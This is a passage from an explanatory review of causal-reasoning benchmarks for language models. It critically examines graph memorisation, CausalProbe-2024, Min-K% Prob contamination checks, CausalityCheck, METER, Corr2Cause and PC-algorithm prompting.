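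Babakov and colleagues excluded Alarm and Insurance from their main experiments as contaminated. This was a sensible precaution, although GPT-4 recited Alarm too inaccurately for the recitation to have helped it much. They also ran a useful control with the titles of two papers that don't exist. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 still listed plausible variables for these, so a model that names a few variables correctly may only have guessed them from the title.

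### From Asia to the newer graphs

Srivastava and colleagues wanted graphs that GPT-4 could not have memorised, so they collected four from papers published after its 2021 training cutoff. One covers Alzheimer's disease and has 11 variables, such as age, education and brain volume, and 19 arrows. Two cover COVID-19, one limited to the respiratory system (11 variables, 20 arrows) and one that includes complications in other organs (63 variables, 138 arrows). The fourth covers bus delays in Sweden. Its authors didn't know the full graph, so they listed ten arrows that should be present and ten that should be absent.

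In the best-performing language-model method, the model first names the variables that have no causes in the list, then works outwards, naming what each variable causes. The method does not use the data. It scored 0.93 on the Asia graph but lower on the Alzheimer's graph, where the paper's headline figure is 0.54 and its detailed results give 0.56. The 0.56 corresponds to 13 arrows drawn, nine of them correct.

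They also combined the language model with the PC algorithm, a standard statistical method that starts by linking every pair of variables. PC removes a link if the two variables are independent, either outright or when some of the other variables are held fixed. In this hybrid, PC cannot remove links that the language model proposed, and the language model's choice of direction for a link takes priority over PC's. The headline score for the hybrid on the Alzheimer's graph is 0.67, but the detailed results give 0.66 or 0.73, depending on which independence test PC uses.

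| F1 | Best statistical method alone | Language model alone | Hybrid (two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.66, 0.73 |
| COVID-19, respiratory | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.71, 0.60 |
| Swedish buses | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.67, 0.50 |
| COVID-19, complications | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07, 0.06 |

The researchers simulated the data for these results from the expert graphs, using randomly generated nonlinear relationships between the variables, so the data agree with the answer key. Data from real patients might not, and the hybrid's advantage could be smaller there. On a second set of simulated data, with linear relationships, one version of PC alone matched the best hybrid on the bus graph (both scored 0.72).

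The fall from 0.93 to 0.54 shows that a score on Asia is a poor guide to how a model will do on a new scientific problem. It doesn't show how much of the 0.93 came from memory, because the two graphs differ in difficulty as well as age. This comparison has the same flaw as the raw recovery rates in the hospital example. Asia has eight arrows among eight familiar variables, while the Alzheimer's graph has more than twice as many arrows and includes measurements from brain scans.

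The five experts who contributed to the Alzheimer's graph disagreed about it, and its makers kept an arrow if at least two of them agreed on it. The answer key can therefore contain arrows that three of the five experts left out, and a model that also leaves them out loses points. Srivastava and colleagues mention the disagreement but don't score the individual experts against the consensus. Without that comparison, it's hard to say whether 0.56 is a bad score. It would be rather good if a typical expert scored 0.6.

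Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1, which came out after the graphs and could have been trained on them. GPT-4 Turbo did better than the earlier model on the Alzheimer's graph and slightly worse on the respiratory one. They conclude that memorisation is unlikely because the graphs appear so rarely in training data. That is plausible, but the earlier model's training cutoff guaranteed that it hadn't seen the graphs, and current models lack that guarantee. The researchers recommend building new benchmarks from each year's papers.

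### Why the edge test scored zero

GPT-4 scored 0.00 on the edge test for the Alzheimer's graph, but the discovery method found nine of the 19 arrows from the same list of variables. Ignorance can't explain the zero, because someone who drew 13 of the 110 possible arrows between the 11 variables at random would get about two right. GPT-4 also scored zero on all four newer graphs, however many arrows it was given.

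The wording of the prompt is the most likely explanation. In the edge test, the model gets the name of a dataset and has to list its "remaining edges". A model that doesn't recognise the dataset may decline to answer or return an empty list. In the discovery method, the model has to identify what causes what, which it can do from general knowledge. Variable names that didn't exactly match the key could also produce zeros. Srivastava and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy.

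If the prompt is the cause, the zeros are some evidence that GPT-4 had no stored copy of these graphs. But they also mean that the edge test partly measures whether a model will attempt an answer. On Asia, GPT-4 may have recognised the name and worked out the arrows from general information about lungs. Testers could check this by running the edge test on an old graph under a made-up dataset name. If the score stayed at 1.00, the model would not need to recognise the dataset to get the arrows right.

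When GPT-4 was given three quarters of the variables in the respiratory COVID-19 graph and the arrows between them, it named all the missing variables correctly, but when it was given the same share of variables without arrows, it named none. If it had memorised the graph, it should have done well both times, and arrows between the given variables shouldn't reveal the names of the missing ones. Something in the prompt or the scoring may have given the names away, so individual scores in these results deserve some caution.

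### Later checks for memorised graphs

*DMCD* (KaPatel, Nikiforova and colleagues, 2026) looked for memorisation in a system where GPT-5.2 drafts a graph from variable descriptions and then revises it using statistical tests. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to complete a distinctive sentence from each benchmark's paper, and it made up the endings. They also asked it to identify, from the variable descriptions, which paper had used the dataset, and it either couldn't identify one or named the wrong one. These probes would catch a model that could recall the papers well, but a model can reproduce a graph from memory without being able to quote or identify the paper it came from.

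Their other experiments changed the inputs. The published graph for a simulated chemical plant labels its variables X1, X2 and so on. When GPT-5.2 was given only those labels, the system's F1 fell from 0.21 to 0.07, so GPT-5.2 had not stored the graph in that form. Another experiment replaced the variable names in a set of weather-station measurements with neutral labels and reworded the descriptions without changing their meaning. F1 was 0.79, compared with 0.75 before. The same changes lowered F1 on one group of computer-monitoring datasets, from 0.42 to 0.33 and from 0.61 to 0.49.

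KaPatel and colleagues found no evidence of memorised graphs and conclude that the system works from the meaning of the variables. Their results support that, but a model would also use meaning to recall separate facts, such as that sunlight warms the air. Disguising the names doesn't always hide a famous graph. The audit in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* rated Asia, Alarm, Child, Insurance and several others as easy to identify despite altered names, and the auditing model matched the altered names to the originals. The audit also found names that state a causal link, such as one for a clotting disorder "induced" by a vaccine.

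*When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* (2026) tests how much models rely on a benchmark's name and on the descriptions of its variables when they judge the direction of arrows. Removing the name reduced accuracy much less than shuffling the descriptions so that they no longer matched the variables. This suggests that models rely mainly on what the variables are, although the paper does not rule out familiarity with the benchmarks.

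A simpler check is to ask the model to list a dataset's variables, as Babakov and colleagues did. Batool, Qiu and colleagues (2026), whose method reconciles a graph drawn by a language model with one inferred from data, asked this of three models, giving them the name of each dataset and the title of its paper. GPT-4o named all 11 variables in Sachs, a widely used graph of signalling proteins in cells, but matched only zero to four names on each of the other five datasets. Batool and colleagues therefore left Sachs out of their main results.

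Batool and colleagues' own scores show that this check is a poor guide to how well a model judges the arrows. When they asked GPT-4o to judge possible arrows from the variable names alone, it scored only 0.32 on Sachs, the one dataset whose variables it could recite. It could name just one of the nine variables in another Alzheimer's graph, different from the one above, yet it scored 0.51 there from the names and 0.67 with descriptions added. The paper that introduced this second Alzheimer's dataset came out in 2026, well after GPT-4o, so this is fairly good evidence that a model can get much of a graph right without having seen it. Batool and colleagues also accept that low recall doesn't rule out exposure. None of the models named any variable in Coma, even though it is a widely used network from 1984.

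These methods try to find out whether a model has seen a graph, but to interpret a score we need to know how much seeing it helped. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured this directly for programming tasks. Singh wrote 2,048 new tasks, each with four possible answers and no way to work out the right one, then gave two copies of a model extra training. One copy saw the answers to half the tasks and the other saw the answers to the rest, so each task had a score with exposure and a score without it. Because both scores are for the same task, difficulty can't explain the difference between them, whereas it might explain a difference between scores on Asia and the Alzheimer's graph.

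Exposure to the answers during training raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points across two models and two programming languages. Most of that gain remained when Singh reworded the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points remained when Singh also renamed the tables and data fields. Each answer had appeared dozens of times in the training data, but the models still got most of the tasks wrong.

Singh's figures can't be used to correct scores on causal graphs. The tasks involved databases and short Python programs, and the exposure came from deliberate extra training, not from text on the web. The answers were also arbitrary, whereas a model can work out much of the Asia graph without having seen it, so exposure might add little to its score. Researchers could still use the same design by training one copy of a model on an unpublished expert graph and comparing its score with that of an otherwise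 identical copy. Until someone does this for successors to the BNLearn graphs, the cautious approach is to follow *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026), which reports BNLearn results for comparison with earlier work but does not treat them as its main evidence.

### When recall is what a scientist wants

A scientist who wants a correct graph may not care whether the model inferred an arrow or remembered it. Srivastava and colleagues point out that most studies combine familiar variables with new ones. A team investigating a new blood marker for Alzheimer's might also have data on age, education and brain volume. If a model can fill in the known arrows between the familiar variables, the team can concentrate on the marker. A benchmark for this use could keep the well-known relationships but score the arrows to and from new variables separately, since the scientist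 can't look those up.

Recalled knowledge is most valuable when data are scarce. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) tested this on predicting numbers, not on drawing graphs. When models had only five examples to learn from, using real variable names instead of anonymous labels improved predictions in 93 of 100 model-dataset combinations. Zhang and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink as data accumulate, but their results are mixed. When the sample grew from 100 to 250, their hybrid's advantage over a purely statistical method fell from 14.6 errors to 5.8 on Alarm but rose from 2.0 to 4.4 on Child.

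Relying on what a language model recalls does harm when the accepted view is wrong. In Srivastava and colleagues' hybrid, PC must keep every link that the language model proposes, even if the data indicate that the two variables are independent. A mistaken link that the model learned from the literature would therefore stay in the graph, however much data the scientist collected. Srivastava and colleagues tried removing the links with the weakest statistical support afterwards, but this lowered the scores, as one would expect when the answer key records what experts believe.

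## Questions drawn from recent news

Most causal benchmarks use questions about a single cause or effect in an everyday situation, not a whole graph. Models can memorise these questions as easily as they can memorise published graphs. In 2024, a group of researchers tried to avoid this by basing their questions on news from after the models' training data ended.

### Everyday causes

The best-known older test is the Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA), from 2011. According to Gordon's web page for the benchmark, *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, it has 1,000 questions, each with a premise and two options, so random guessing scores 50%. *Improving Commonsense Causal Reasoning* (2021) gives an example in which the premise is that some bananas ripened, and the model has to pick the more plausible effect, "We squeezed them" or "We ate them".

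Answering correctly requires applying the knowledge that people eat bananas once they are ripe, which the question doesn't supply, to the premise. This inference is a very small step, so a correct answer is mostly evidence of causal knowledge. It may not even be evidence of that, because words like "ripe" and "ate" often occur together in text.

Another test, *e-CARE* (Du, Ding and colleagues, 2022), has the same two-option format and more than 21,000 questions, which crowd workers wrote from general statements about the world. It also includes written explanations of why each cause has its effect, and the models of the time had particular trouble producing valid explanations themselves. A model that picks the right option but can't explain it may have learned the association without the principle behind it.

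### CausalProbe-2024

*Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two levels of causal reasoning. Level-1 reasoning quickly retrieves causal knowledge from the model's parameters or the text of the question. Level-2 reasoning is slower and uses such knowledge to work out causal relations, including new ones. The distinction follows Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and is unrelated to the levels of Pearl's hierarchy. Chi and colleagues hypothesize that language models are capable only of level 1.

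CausalProbe-2024 draws on 3,669 BBC and Guardian articles published between January and April 2024, after the training cut-offs of the four models tested, which ranged from September 2021 (GPT-3.5) to August 2023 (Claude 3 Opus). Each question comes with a short background passage. GPT-3.5 wrote 3,461 questions for an easy version and the same number for a hard one. For the hard version, it summarised an article, listed causes and effects from the summary, and invented false cause-effect pairs to use as wrong options. In a third version, written by GPT-4o mini, each question has one to four correct options.

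The results are now of historical interest, since all four models are several generations old.

| | Options | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 2 | 75% | 94% | 95% | 99% |
| e-CARE | 2 | 68% | 78% | 81% | 86% |
| CausalProbe, hard | 4 | 57% | 65% | 67% | 69% |

On the easy version, the scores were 62%, 72%, 73% and 76%. Chi and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the text being new, and conclude that the models relied on causal knowledge from their training data.

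### Does a lower score on new text show a lack of reasoning?

The easy and hard versions of CausalProbe use the same articles, yet every model scored five to seven points lower on the hard one. The age of the text can't explain that difference, so question design affects scores. COPA and CausalProbe differ in design much more than these two versions do.

One design difference is the number of answer options. A standard correction for guessing is (score − chance) / (1 − chance), which gives random guessing a score of zero. After this correction, Llama 2 did better on the hard version of CausalProbe (42%) than on e-CARE (37%), and Llama 3 did about equally well on both (54% and 56%). GPT-3.5 still dropped from 63% to 56%, and Claude 3 Opus from 72% to 59%. The correction assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer is equally likely to pick any option, which is only roughly true, but it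 removes most of the apparent gap between e-CARE and CausalProbe for three of the four models. The gap between COPA and CausalProbe remains large for all except Llama 2.

Scores also didn't fall steadily as the text got newer, although Chi and colleagues say they did. Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus all scored seven to eight points higher on CausalNet, a set of questions that ChatGPT generated, than on the older e-CARE.

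Faulty questions explain a little of the drop. Three volunteers answered each of 260 hard questions, and on 232 at least two agreed with the answer key. Claude 3 Opus scored 73% on those 232, four points above its score on the full set. In an earlier trial, 17 volunteers answered 20 hard questions and got 87% right on average. So people did better than the models on these questions, which gives some support to Chi and colleagues' view that the models had a real weakness.

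Weak causal reasoning may not be the explanation, however. The researchers limited answers to 50 tokens (words or parts of words), or 128 when they asked for step-by-step reasoning. Even 128 tokens, about a hundred words, may have been too few for a kind of reasoning that they define as slow. GPT-3.5 also matched its own answer key only 67% of the time. It wrote the questions from a whole article but answered them from a short passage, so some questions may depend on details that the passage leaves out.

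A high score would have been just as hard to interpret. Many of the answers are in the passage, and finding an answer there counts as level 1 under Chi and colleagues' definition. New articles also describe familiar kinds of causes. A model that wasn't trained on any text about a particular flood in 2024 has still learned from text about hundreds of other floods that floods close roads. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that the training data may include similar events.

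The missing control is a set of hard questions written by GPT-3.5 in the same way from older BBC and Guardian articles, such as those from 2019. The difference in scores between the two sets would be a much better estimate of the effect of new text. Even then, lower scores on the newer articles would show only that familiarity helps. Claude 3 Opus got 69% on four-option questions about events that weren't in its training data, so it was doing something other than recalling those events.

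The version with several correct options was meant to make guessing harder. All four models did badly when they had to choose every correct option and no others. Under a more lenient rule, which allowed models to miss correct options but not to choose wrong ones, GPT-3.5 scored about 75% and Claude 3 Opus about 85%. Chi and colleagues take this as an encouraging sign that the models rarely infer causes where there are none. But most of these questions have two or three correct options out of four, and a model that picked one option at random would score between 50% and 75% on those.

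### The check for exposure

As a second safeguard, Chi and colleagues used Min-K% Prob, a method for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, introduced it. A language model gives every token in a text a probability based on the tokens before it. The method selects the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages their logarithms:

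Min-K% Prob(x) = (1/E) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the selected tokens and E is their number. An unseen text probably contains a few words that the model finds very unlikely, while a text from the training data should contain fewer. A higher average therefore suggests that the model has seen the text.

Chi and colleagues report the average with its sign reversed, so a lower number suggests that the model saw the text in training. With K = 20, Llama 3's figures were 12.2 for COPA, 13.0 for e-CARE, 7.3 for the easy version of CausalProbe and 7.8 for the hard one. They mistakenly interpret low numbers as a sign of fresh text. Under Shi and colleagues' rule, these figures would mean that Llama 3 was more likely to have seen the CausalProbe questions than COPA, even though its training data ended in March 2023 and the articles came out in 2024.

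Other differences between the two kinds of text probably explain this. A COPA item is two or three short sentences, and little in them makes the next word predictable. A CausalProbe item has a passage followed by a question and options that repeat words from the passage, all in a chatbot's smooth prose. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% Prob tends to misclassify unseen text as training data when the text consists of common words.

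The method is also weak in general. Shi and colleagues tested it on Wikipedia pages from before and after the models' training, and it ranked a seen page above an unseen one 72% of the time on average (guessing would give 50%). Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, found that the figure fell to about 50% when the seen and unseen pages came from the same period. When they replaced the seen pages with older pages that the models had not trained on, the method still picked these over new pages as training data about 70% of the time, so it had been detecting the period of the text rather than whether the model had seen it. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) warns against accidental differences of this kind between the two sets of texts. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) puts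 the method's average at 56% to 62% across five open models.

The mistake does little damage to the benchmark, because the publication dates are much better evidence that the articles were new to the models.

### Whether next-token prediction gets in the way

Chi and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect only level-1 reasoning. Language models learn to predict each token from the ones before it, and the researchers say this assumes that earlier values determine later ones. But sentences often don't present events in causal order. Their example mentions rain, a school closure, staying away from school and learning a programming language at home, but not in causal order. They conclude that a model trained this way has trouble learning the real causal relations and relies instead on phrases it has often seen.

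The premise is mistaken. Predicting text from left to right doesn't assume that earlier words cause later ones, because any joint distribution can be split into conditional probabilities in any order:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y).

In the hospital example, half the patients got the treatment and 58% of those recovered, so 29% of all patients were both treated and recovered. Starting from the effect gives the same figure, since 65% of all patients recovered and 44.6% of those had been treated. A model therefore loses no information when a sentence puts the effect first, as in "she recovered because she had the treatment."

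The equation doesn't show that next-token prediction is enough for causal reasoning. Both ways of splitting the distribution describe the same observations, and neither determines what would happen under an intervention. But that limitation comes from the data and would apply equally to a model that predicted words in another order. A reasonable version of the argument would be that some orders may be harder than others for a real network to learn. Testing that requires experiments that vary only the order, and Chi and colleagues don't provide any. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's small network, described earlier, learned to answer new counterfactual questions purely from next-token prediction, which is a counterexample to any general claim that such training can't produce causal reasoning.

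*CausalityCheck* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on material derived from CausalProbe. One of them, Dream 7B, generates text by repeatedly refining a whole passage instead of writing from left to right. It scored 54% overall, below two left-to-right models of similar size, Qwen3-8B and GLM-4-9B (both 59%). The models also differ in their training data, so this isn't strong evidence, but it gives no sign that left-to-right prediction held the other models back.

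### One set of questions, several tasks

The main purpose of CausalityCheck is to find out whether a model that answers a causal question correctly can also handle other tasks based on the same passage. Besides the original question, there are three:

- Decide whether the passage contains enough information to answer the question. In half the cases, the key cause is missing.
- Decide whether a proposed causal chain is valid.
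- Classify a conclusion as correct and reliable, correct but prone to error, incorrect but nearly right, or incorrect and unreliable.

Each task comes in four variants: the original wording, a rewording, one with an irrelevant detail added, and one with an invented term replacing a key name. GPT-5 generated 43,200 items from 1,200 hard CausalProbe questions. The researchers sampled a quarter of the items, and 8,920 passed screening.

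| | Original question | Enough information? | Valid chain? | Four-way verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 82% | 59% | 44% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 85% | 56% | 42% |
| Grok 4 | 99% | 72% | 77% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 86% | 49% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 79% | 49% | 34% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 73% | 60% | 43% | 28% |

Li, Duo and colleagues attribute the near-perfect scores on the original questions to contamination, because news from 2024 is now in the models' training data. Any benchmark based on recent news develops this problem as the news ages. But the scores could also be high because the models are much stronger than those of 2024, or because only 88 of the 300 sampled questions in their original wording passed screening, presumably the clearest ones. Replacing a key name with an invented term left the scores almost unchanged,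 which is some evidence against contamination, although a model might still recognise the rest of the article.

The results for causal chains are more surprising, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than guessing. In one passage, growing interest in AI has increased media coverage, and some experts want the coverage to be more balanced. According to the answer key, a chain that ends with the media having more responsibility to report accurately is valid, but one that ends with journalists understanding AI better is not. In most variants of this item, the passage states neither outcome. A model would score 50% if it accepted every plausible chain or if it rejected every chain that the passage doesn't spell out. The low scores may therefore reflect how models interpret "valid" as well as how well they follow causes. However, Grok 4 scored 77%, which suggests that the answer key isn't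 arbitrary.

The four-way verdict is a poor measure. The people who checked the items agreed on it less than on the other tasks, and the paper classifies one conclusion about AI reporting as correct but prone to error in one place and as incorrect but nearly right in another. That weakness also undermines one of the study's main conclusions. Most models did better overall when an invented term replaced a real name, which Li, Duo and colleagues take as evidence that the models normally rely on what they remember about real things. But GPT-5.1's whole improvement came from the verdict task, where its score rose from about 35% to 60%. Its scores on the other three tasks stayed level or fell slightly.

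Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an exception, judging 93% of causal chains correctly when they contained invented terms and about 48% otherwise. Three repeat runs gave the same result. Based on the passage about AI reporting, the researchers suggest that the model avoids negative conclusions about AI. That could explain its answers on this passage, but it could hardly explain a 45-point gap across hundreds of items on business, climate and world news.

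### Three levels of question about the same passage

*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the passage fixed and varies the question, following Pearl's hierarchy. Each of its 4,145 passages has three questions with five options each. The first asks for a cause or effect described in the passage, the second asks what a new action would lead to, and the third asks what would have happened if some past event had been different. The first question does not test association in Pearl's sense, since the passage already describes a causal relation.

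To limit recall, the researchers showed pairs of events to three models without the passage, and kept only the pairs that all three judged to have no inherent causal link. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the answers to the second and third questions, and people edited them. These are the scores without worked examples in the prompt:

| | Cause or effect in the passage | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
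| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.3% | 71.5% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.0% | 53.5% | 43.3% |

The two Qwen models are almost equally good at finding causes in a passage, but the larger one scores 18 points higher on both interventions and counterfactuals. A benchmark that only tested finding causes, like most of those based on news, would not have shown this difference.

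Some of the decline from left to right may come from the answer key. According to one sample passage, Aimery of Cyprus may have taken the title of king around April or May 1196, "because" the Pope called him king in a letter that December. The letter is a historian's evidence for the date and can't have caused something that happened months earlier, but the key gives it as the reason Aimery took the title. An option marked wrong has the causal direction right: taking the title led the Pope to call him king. A model that reasons correctly would therefore lose the point.

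The counterfactual question about the same passage is what would have happened if the Pope had called Aimery only "Lord of Cyprus". The keyed answer is that Aimery would have had to make concessions to the new archdiocese, and one of the options marked wrong is that he would have asked the Holy Roman Emperor for a royal title. The passage supports neither, just as the hospital's figures couldn't determine what treatment would have done for a particular patient. But five students who answered the questions for 100 passages chose the keyed counterfactual answer 91% of the time, so most items are probably clearer than this one.

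The researchers also looked for a cause of the decline inside Qwen3-4B. In the network's first 24 layers, they blocked the direct flow of information from the evidence in each passage to the answer options. Accuracy on the first type of question fell from 83% to 58%, but accuracy on interventions and counterfactuals hardly changed. Li, Huang and colleagues conclude that the model makes little use of the passage on the harder questions and relies on general knowledge instead. That fits its low scores, but the evidence could still have reached the options indirectly, through the words of the question. Separately, repeating the evidence in the prompt raised the average accuracy of three small models by only 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the type of question, which suggests that overlooking the evidence was a small part of the problem.

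## Inferring causes from correlations between unnamed variables

A model can use general knowledge to answer questions about even a recent news story, but not about variables called A, B and C. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) used such variables in Corr2Cause, the benchmark they introduced in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* Each question lists which variables correlate and which are independent, and the model must judge whether a causal claim follows.

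### One item in full

A short item has three statements about three variables:

- A correlates with B.
- B correlates with C.
- A is independent of C.

Does it follow that A directly causes B?

The question also states that the variables form a closed system, so there are no hidden common causes, and that the list of statistical relations is complete. Jin and colleagues also assume that causal arrows never form a loop. Finally, they assume *faithfulness*, which means that two variables are independent only when the graph's structure implies it, not because two effects happen to cancel out.

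Nothing in the list makes A and B independent, so there must be an arrow between them, and the same goes for B and C. A and C are independent, so there is no arrow between them. That leaves four possible graphs:

| Graph | A and C | A and C when B is held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | correlated | independent |
| A ← B ← C | correlated | independent |
| A ← B → C | correlated | independent |
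| A → B ← C | independent | correlated |

Only the last graph fits. B is a collider, A directly causes B, and the answer is "yes".

Suppose instead that A and C correlate, and the third statement is "A is independent of C given B". The first three graphs fit, but A causes B in only one of them. The answer is now "no", even though the claim might be true.

Graphs that imply the same independences form a *Markov equivalence class*, and no amount of observational data can distinguish them without further assumptions. Two graphs belong to the same class if they link the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and have the same *v-structures*, which are colliders whose two causes are not linked to each other. The first three graphs in the table form one class, and the fourth is alone in its class.

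Corr2Cause labels a claim "yes" if it is true in every causal graph consistent with the given correlations, and "no" otherwise. A "no" can therefore mean either that the claim is false or that the correlations don't determine whether it is true.

Jin and colleagues generated all 6,325 differently shaped graphs with two to six variables, which fall into 2,376 classes. For each pair of variables, they asked about direct causes, indirect causes, common causes and common effects, which produced 207,972 questions. The answer is "yes" for 18.6% of all the questions, but for only three of the 90 about three variables. Those three are the true claims about the collider above: A causes B, C causes B, and A and C have a common effect.

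### Why accuracy misleads here

Jin and colleagues tested 17 models, which had to answer with only "Yes" or "No". About 15% of the correct answers in the test set were "yes", so a program that always answered "no" would have an accuracy of 84.8%. None of the models beat that, and the only one that matched it, a small version of GPT-3, did so by always answering "no".

The main score is therefore F1, calculated for "yes" answers. Precision is the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of valid claims that it accepts. A program that always answers "no" has an F1 of zero.

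| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0% | 0% | 0 | 84.8% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 15.2% | 100% | 26.4 | 15.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.8% | 27.8% | 21.7 | 69.5% |
| GPT-4 | 20.9% | 47.7% | 29.1 | 64.6% |
| BART | 31.6% | 35.4% | 33.4 | 78.5% |

BART, the best of the 17, is a much smaller model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

F1 can also be misleading. GPT-3 Curie answered "yes" to every question and scored 26.4, higher than both GPT-3.5 and the paper's random baseline of 20.4. GPT-4 scored less than three points higher than Curie. An F1 below about 30 on this test is therefore hard to distinguish from no skill, and it needs to be read alongside precision and recall.

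GPT-4 answered "no" to every claim that one variable directly causes another, and "yes" to roughly 86% of the claims that two variables have a common cause. Someone would answer in much the same way if they ignored the premises and applied the slogan that correlation doesn't imply causation because there may be a confounder. This looks like recitation, although a model that has to answer in one word has little opportunity to do anything else.

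### Fine-tuned models and changed letters

Jin and colleagues then trained 17 models on about 206,000 Corr2Cause questions. The best, RoBERTa-Large, reached an F1 of 94.7. To find out whether it had learned the method, they changed the test questions without changing their logic. Rewording the claims (for instance, "directly affects" instead of "directly causes") lowered its score to 55.5, and replacing A, B, C with Z, Y, X lowered it to 67.9. The same letter change lowered GPT-2's score from 89.2 to 31.7.

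The original questions contained shortcuts. Phrases from the template for indirect causes, such as "a cause for" and "a direct one", appeared mostly in claims with the answer "no". Some letters were also associated with "no", such as D in "for D but". The researchers seem to have drawn the test questions individually rather than by graph, so the premises of a test question will usually also appear in the training data with a different claim.

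After the letters changed, RoBERTa-Large labeled only 18% to 30% of the valid claims about indirect causes as valid. When it did label such a claim valid, it was still right 83% to 91% of the time, depending on the wording, so it was not guessing at random. Without its usual cues, it mostly answered "no". It may have learned part of the method, but much less than its score of 94.7 suggested.

### The PC algorithm, step by step

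The PC algorithm, which Srivastava and colleagues combined with a language model to reconstruct graphs, can also solve these questions. Named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, it has four steps:

1. Link every pair of variables.
2. Remove the link between two variables if they are independent, either outright or when some set of other variables is held fixed. Keep a note of that set.
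3. Find each chain of two links, X–Z–Y, in which X and Y are not linked. If Z was not in the set that made X and Y independent, Z is a collider, so draw X → Z ← Y.
4. Direct any remaining links whose direction is forced, because the other direction would create a new v-structure or a loop.

In the first item above, step 2 removes the link between A and C without holding any variable fixed. Since B was not held fixed, step 3 makes it a collider. In the second item, A and C become independent only when B is held fixed, so B is not a collider and both links stay undirected.

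Step 4 matters in larger systems. Suppose we add a variable D to the first item, linked only to B, and that A and D are independent given B. This independence rules out an arrow from D to B, because that arrow would make B a collider between A and D. The arrow must therefore run from B to D, so A indirectly causes D. The result is a partly directed graph that represents the whole equivalence class. A claim that one variable directly causes another is valid if the graph has a fixed arrow from the first to the second.

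Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, split the PC algorithm into eight questions that the model answers one at a time, a method they call PC-SubQ. Each prompt includes worked examples of that step and the answers it needs from earlier steps, but not the earlier reasoning. Of the five models they tested, Google's PaLM 2 gained the most. Its F1 rose from 30 with ordinary worked examples to 64 with PC-SubQ. All five did better with PC-SubQ than with a prompt that only suggested using the PC algorithm.

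The gains don't seem to depend on particular letters. When Sgouritsa and colleagues changed the letters in the worked examples so they no longer matched the test questions, PaLM 2 did just as well. Rewording the examples lowered its performance only slightly.

They also report that PaLM 2's accuracy was close to 100% with two, three or four variables and fell with five or six, and conclude that complex problems are harder. That may be true, but these figures are poor evidence for it. The answer is "no" to every two-variable and four-variable question in their test set and to nearly all the three-variable ones, so a program that always said "no" would show much the same pattern.

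### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, do much better. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. They first used a single prompt that listed the steps of the PC algorithm and told the model to apply them. They then split the work into four prompts: find the links, find the v-structures, direct the remaining links and judge the claim. A small program passed each answer to the next prompt.

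*Structured Thinking Matters* (Sun, Nogueira and Silva, 2025) compared two ways of prompting Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. In one, the model had to answer just "Yes" or "No", and in the other, it first wrote out the stated correlations and independences as a graph.

| Model | What the prompt asked for | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Yes or no | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | A graph, then an answer | 48.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | PC steps, one prompt | 64.6 |
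| DeepSeek-R1 | PC steps, four prompts | 79.8 |
| o3-mini | PC steps, one prompt | 66.3 |
| o3-mini | PC steps, four prompts | 83.8 |

With four prompts, o3-mini accepted about 140 of the roughly 180 valid claims in the test set and wrongly accepted about 14 invalid ones. Giving a fixed answer or following a slogan would do far worse. The four prompts also took more tokens per question, about 11,000 instead of 4,000 for o3-mini and more than 25,000 instead of 8,000 for DeepSeek-R1.

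DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini both found the links almost perfectly and had an F1 score of 99 on identifying the v-structures. Their scores fell to 90 and 95, respectively, on directing the remaining links, and to 80 and 84 on judging the claim. Some of the last drop comes from earlier mistakes, but the final step is also a different kind of task, because the model has to check a claim against every graph that the partly directed graph allows.

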